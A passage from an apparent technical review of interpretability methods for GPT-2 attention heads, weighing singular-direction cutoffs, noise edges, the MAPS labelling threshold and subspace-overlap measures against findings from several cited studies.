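A researcher who kept the top five directions would see only the first of these three directions. Unless the four directions in between also pointed to names, the head would appear to attend mainly to the start of the text, which is the attention-sink behaviour that many heads share. Names would appear with a cutoff of ten, but the direction with the highest mask would still be missing at 25.

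The other name mover, L9H9, has a similar structure. Its first and seventh directions respond to the start of the text. Its 16th lowers the score of repeated names by an average of 2.3 relative to their first mention, and its 51st favours names that appear early. So part of the head's own QK matrix appears to perform the kind of function researchers usually attribute to the inhibition heads.

*Beyond Components* also tested prompts such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", where the model should continue with a number above 14. In L9H1, the 31st direction added an average of 7.1 to the score of the token "14", compared with 4.8 from the third direction and 2.9 from the 59th of the 64 directions. Weak directions can contribute this much if the residual vectors are large along them, which is the reason for weighting a spectrum by its inputs. But a sensible attention pattern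 wasn't enough for a direction to be kept, since the 26th direction gave "14" its highest score on 91% of prompts and still had a mask of almost zero.

A size-based rule can also make the opposite error and keep a strong direction that the task doesn't use. In one task, the model has to supply a pronoun after text such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". The strongest direction of L11H7's OV matrix has a singular value of 22, while the other pronoun directions listed in *Beyond Components* have values between 4 and 9. The tokens it favours most are "herself", "Her" and "her". Every size-based rule would keep this direction, and someone reading the tokens would probably conclude that the head identifies women. But the direction's average activation was 0.76 for prompts about men and 0.77 for prompts about women, so it can't help to choose between "he" and "she", and its mask was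 close to zero. The direction may exist because *Beyond Components* adds the head's biases to the matrix before decomposing it. A bias writes the same vector whatever the input, so a large one could produce a direction like this.

The model may still need a direction whose mask is near zero. For OV matrices, the method keeps the rejected directions but feeds them activations from an altered prompt that has a different answer. A direction that makes the same necessary contribution on both prompts would therefore get a low mask. The masks show which directions distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, which is only part of what the head does.

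*Beyond Components* tested the pronoun directions by replacing their activations with the average for the opposite gender. This changed 84% of the model's "he" answers to "she", but only 5% of its "she" answers to "he". Also doubling the singular values of those directions raised the figures to 100% and 67%. The directions affect the answer, but at normal strength they account for much less of the "she" answers than of the "he" answers.

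### Are any of these directions below the noise edge?

The table lists directions that Merullo and colleagues selected in the first four heads and *Beyond Components* selected in the rest. It is incomplete because it includes only the directions that the two studies describe.

| Head | Matrix | Task | Selected directions (1 = strongest) | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3H0 | OV | Names | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
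| L8H10 | OV | Names | 2 | 2 |
| L8H6 | OV | Names | 3 | 3 |
| L7H9 | OV | Names | 7 | none |
| L9H6 | QK | Names | 1, 7, 28 | 1 |
| L9H9 | QK | Names | 1, 7, 16, 51 | 1 |
| L9H1 | QK | Years | 3, 31, 32, 37, 59 | 3 |
| L11H8 | OV | Pronouns | 7, 24 | none |
| L6H3 | OV | Pronouns | 31 | none |

None of these studies computed a noise edge, but the position of the weakest directions in the list is enough to show that they fall below it. The edge for a GPT-2 head is 2.04 times the average squared singular value. At most 31 of the 64 squared values can exceed that, because 32 of them would add up to more than the total. The 32nd, 37th, 51st and 59th directions in the table must therefore lie below an edge scaled to the head's own energy. The rebuilt parallel analysis is a little more lenient, with a cutoff of about 1.5 times the average singular value, but it can keep at most 42 directions,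 so it would always discard the 51st and 59th.

The 28th direction of L9H6 is probably below the edge too. If it were above, the top 28 directions would hold at least 89% of the head's energy. In Lee's measurements, the median GPT-2 head needed 49 directions to reach 90%, and a head that needs 49 can have at most 23 above the edge. L9H6 may differ from the median head, but it would have to differ a lot for its 28th direction to be above the edge.

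One would need the singular values themselves to judge directions near the top of the list. Even a second or third direction could fall below the edge, since an untrained head usually has no directions above it.

These examples show that some directions below a noise edge matter to a head's role. They don't show that most do, since the masks excluded the large majority of all directions. A noise edge can still help identify directions that training probably strengthened, but it would be a poor way to decide which directions to leave out of a description of L9H6 or L9H1.

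### A 15% cutoff with a random baseline

Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, uses the whole OV matrix, so its only cutoff is for deciding whether a head has a role. A head's score for a relation is the share of word pairs for which the right answer is among the head's top k tokens. The head gets the label if that share is at least 15%. For most relations k is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies.

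Elhelo and Geva tested this cutoff on random matrices, a direct check that few spectral cutoffs have had. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 trained heads received at least one label, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices. No random matrix received a label in the other five models. If the random matrices are a fair baseline, only about 2% of the labeled heads in GPT-2 XL would be due to chance.

The baseline isn't quite fair, though. The random matrices are the full size of an OV matrix and have independent Gaussian entries, so their rank isn't limited the way a real head's is. In GPT-2 XL, each head can read only 64 of the residual stream's 1,600 dimensions. Projecting tokens into fewer dimensions makes the similarities between them more variable, so a product of two random matrices with the same rank limit might pass the test somewhat more often.

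More seriously, a head can pass without computing the relation. GPT-2's list has 43 country-capital pairs. A head that promotes the same ten capitals for every country will be right for ten pairs, or 23%, and MAPS will label it as a head that maps countries to capitals. A cutoff of 30% would remove the label, but "promotes capital cities" would be a better description at either cutoff. For some relations, no cutoff would help. A head that always has "he", "she", "it" and "they" among its top ten tokens would score close to 100% on matching nouns to pronouns.

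The highest-scoring heads don't have this problem for capitals. One head in Pythia-12B scored 97% on a list of 32 pairs, where a fixed list of ten capitals could reach at most 31%. The doubt concerns heads nearer the cutoff, and there may be many of them. Elhelo and Geva found that scores vary widely between heads and don't separate into high and low groups, so moving the cutoff either way would change which heads have a role. They acknowledge that the random baseline would also have justified a lower cutoff. They tried several values before choosing 15%, but they report random-matrix results only for that value.

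The ablations don't validate the 15% figure either. For each relation, they silenced heads in order of score, and in Pythia-12B they could continue up to 150 heads as long as the score was above zero. Only 31 heads in that model had passed the cutoff for capitals. The large drops in accuracy therefore support the ranking of heads but don't show at what score a head stops having the role.

### Comparing whole subspaces

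The projection kernel (PK) of Yamagiwa and colleagues requires no choice of directions because it compares everything one head writes with everything another reads. Replacing each head's matrix with a projection, which sets all 64 singular values to one, turns the composition score into $\sqrt{\mathrm{PK}}/64$.

Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by each measure and checked how well each ranking picked out 36 heads with known roles. The projection kernel, which ignores singular values, averaged 0.395, while the composition score, which weights directions by them, averaged 0.265. A random ranking would score about 0.25. Merullo and colleagues also improved on the composition score with a method in which the earlier head's singular values cancel. In both cases, the singular values seem to have been part of the noise.

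The two methods give different results for previous-token and induction heads. Merullo and colleagues found no single direction that connected the previous-token head L4H11 to an induction head, but Yamagiwa and colleagues compared whole subspaces and found that L4H11 overlaps strongly with the keys of induction heads. Both results can be true if the connection is spread over many directions. A researcher who required one outlying direction would have missed a connection that is central to how induction heads work.

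The overlap between random subspaces averages about 5.3 out of 64, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 by Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula. Even after a Bonferroni correction for the 9,504 pairs in which one head comes before another, an overlap of about 5.8 would count as significant. That difference is tiny in practice, and its significance depends on random subspaces being the right reference for trained heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using this reference for significance tests, because the overlaps of trained heads had a noticeably different spread even for the pairing that was closest to random.

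They drew the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each type of connection instead of using a significance cutoff, then did the same with 10 and 30. This is one of the few cases where researchers varied a cutoff on a fixed set of heads, although they were selecting connections between heads rather than directions or roles. The diagram was sparser with 10 and much denser with 30. Even with 30, some known connections were missing, including those from the duplicate-token heads to the keys of the inhibition heads. The same diagram led them to L4H7, the identity head discussed earlier.

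### When a role spans several heads

The results of these methods give reasons to doubt their shared assumption that a role belongs to a head or to a direction within one. In GPT-2 XL, MAPS labelled 60 different heads as mapping countries to capitals, and 38% of the labelled heads had relations from more than one broad category, such as factual knowledge and grammar. *Beyond Components* found a direction that detects the start of the text in several heads. In the list experiment of Merullo and colleagues, directions from three heads were needed to represent one set of positions.

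Any cutoff that examines one head at a time can miss a direction that several heads share. Suppose four GPT-2 heads attend equally to the same token, and each OV matrix contains the same learned direction with half the strength of its typical noise. No single head shows an outlier, because the critical strength is about 1.2 times the noise. But the model adds the heads' outputs, which is equivalent to summing their OV matrices. In the sum, the shared direction has a strength of 2, while independent noise partly cancels. By the formula for products of random matrices, the noise edge of the sum is about 1.89 and the shared direction appears at about 2.22, so it would be a clear outlier. Real heads seldom attend so uniformly, so the effect would usually be weaker.

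Parameter decomposition, a newer family of methods, splits the weights of a whole network, rather than of individual heads, into simple parts that add up to the original weights. It trains those parts so that only a few are needed for any one input. A part can extend over several heads, and its directions don't have to be perpendicular to those of other parts. The researcher no longer has to choose a cutoff for each head's spectrum, but still has to decide how heavily to penalise the number of active parts.
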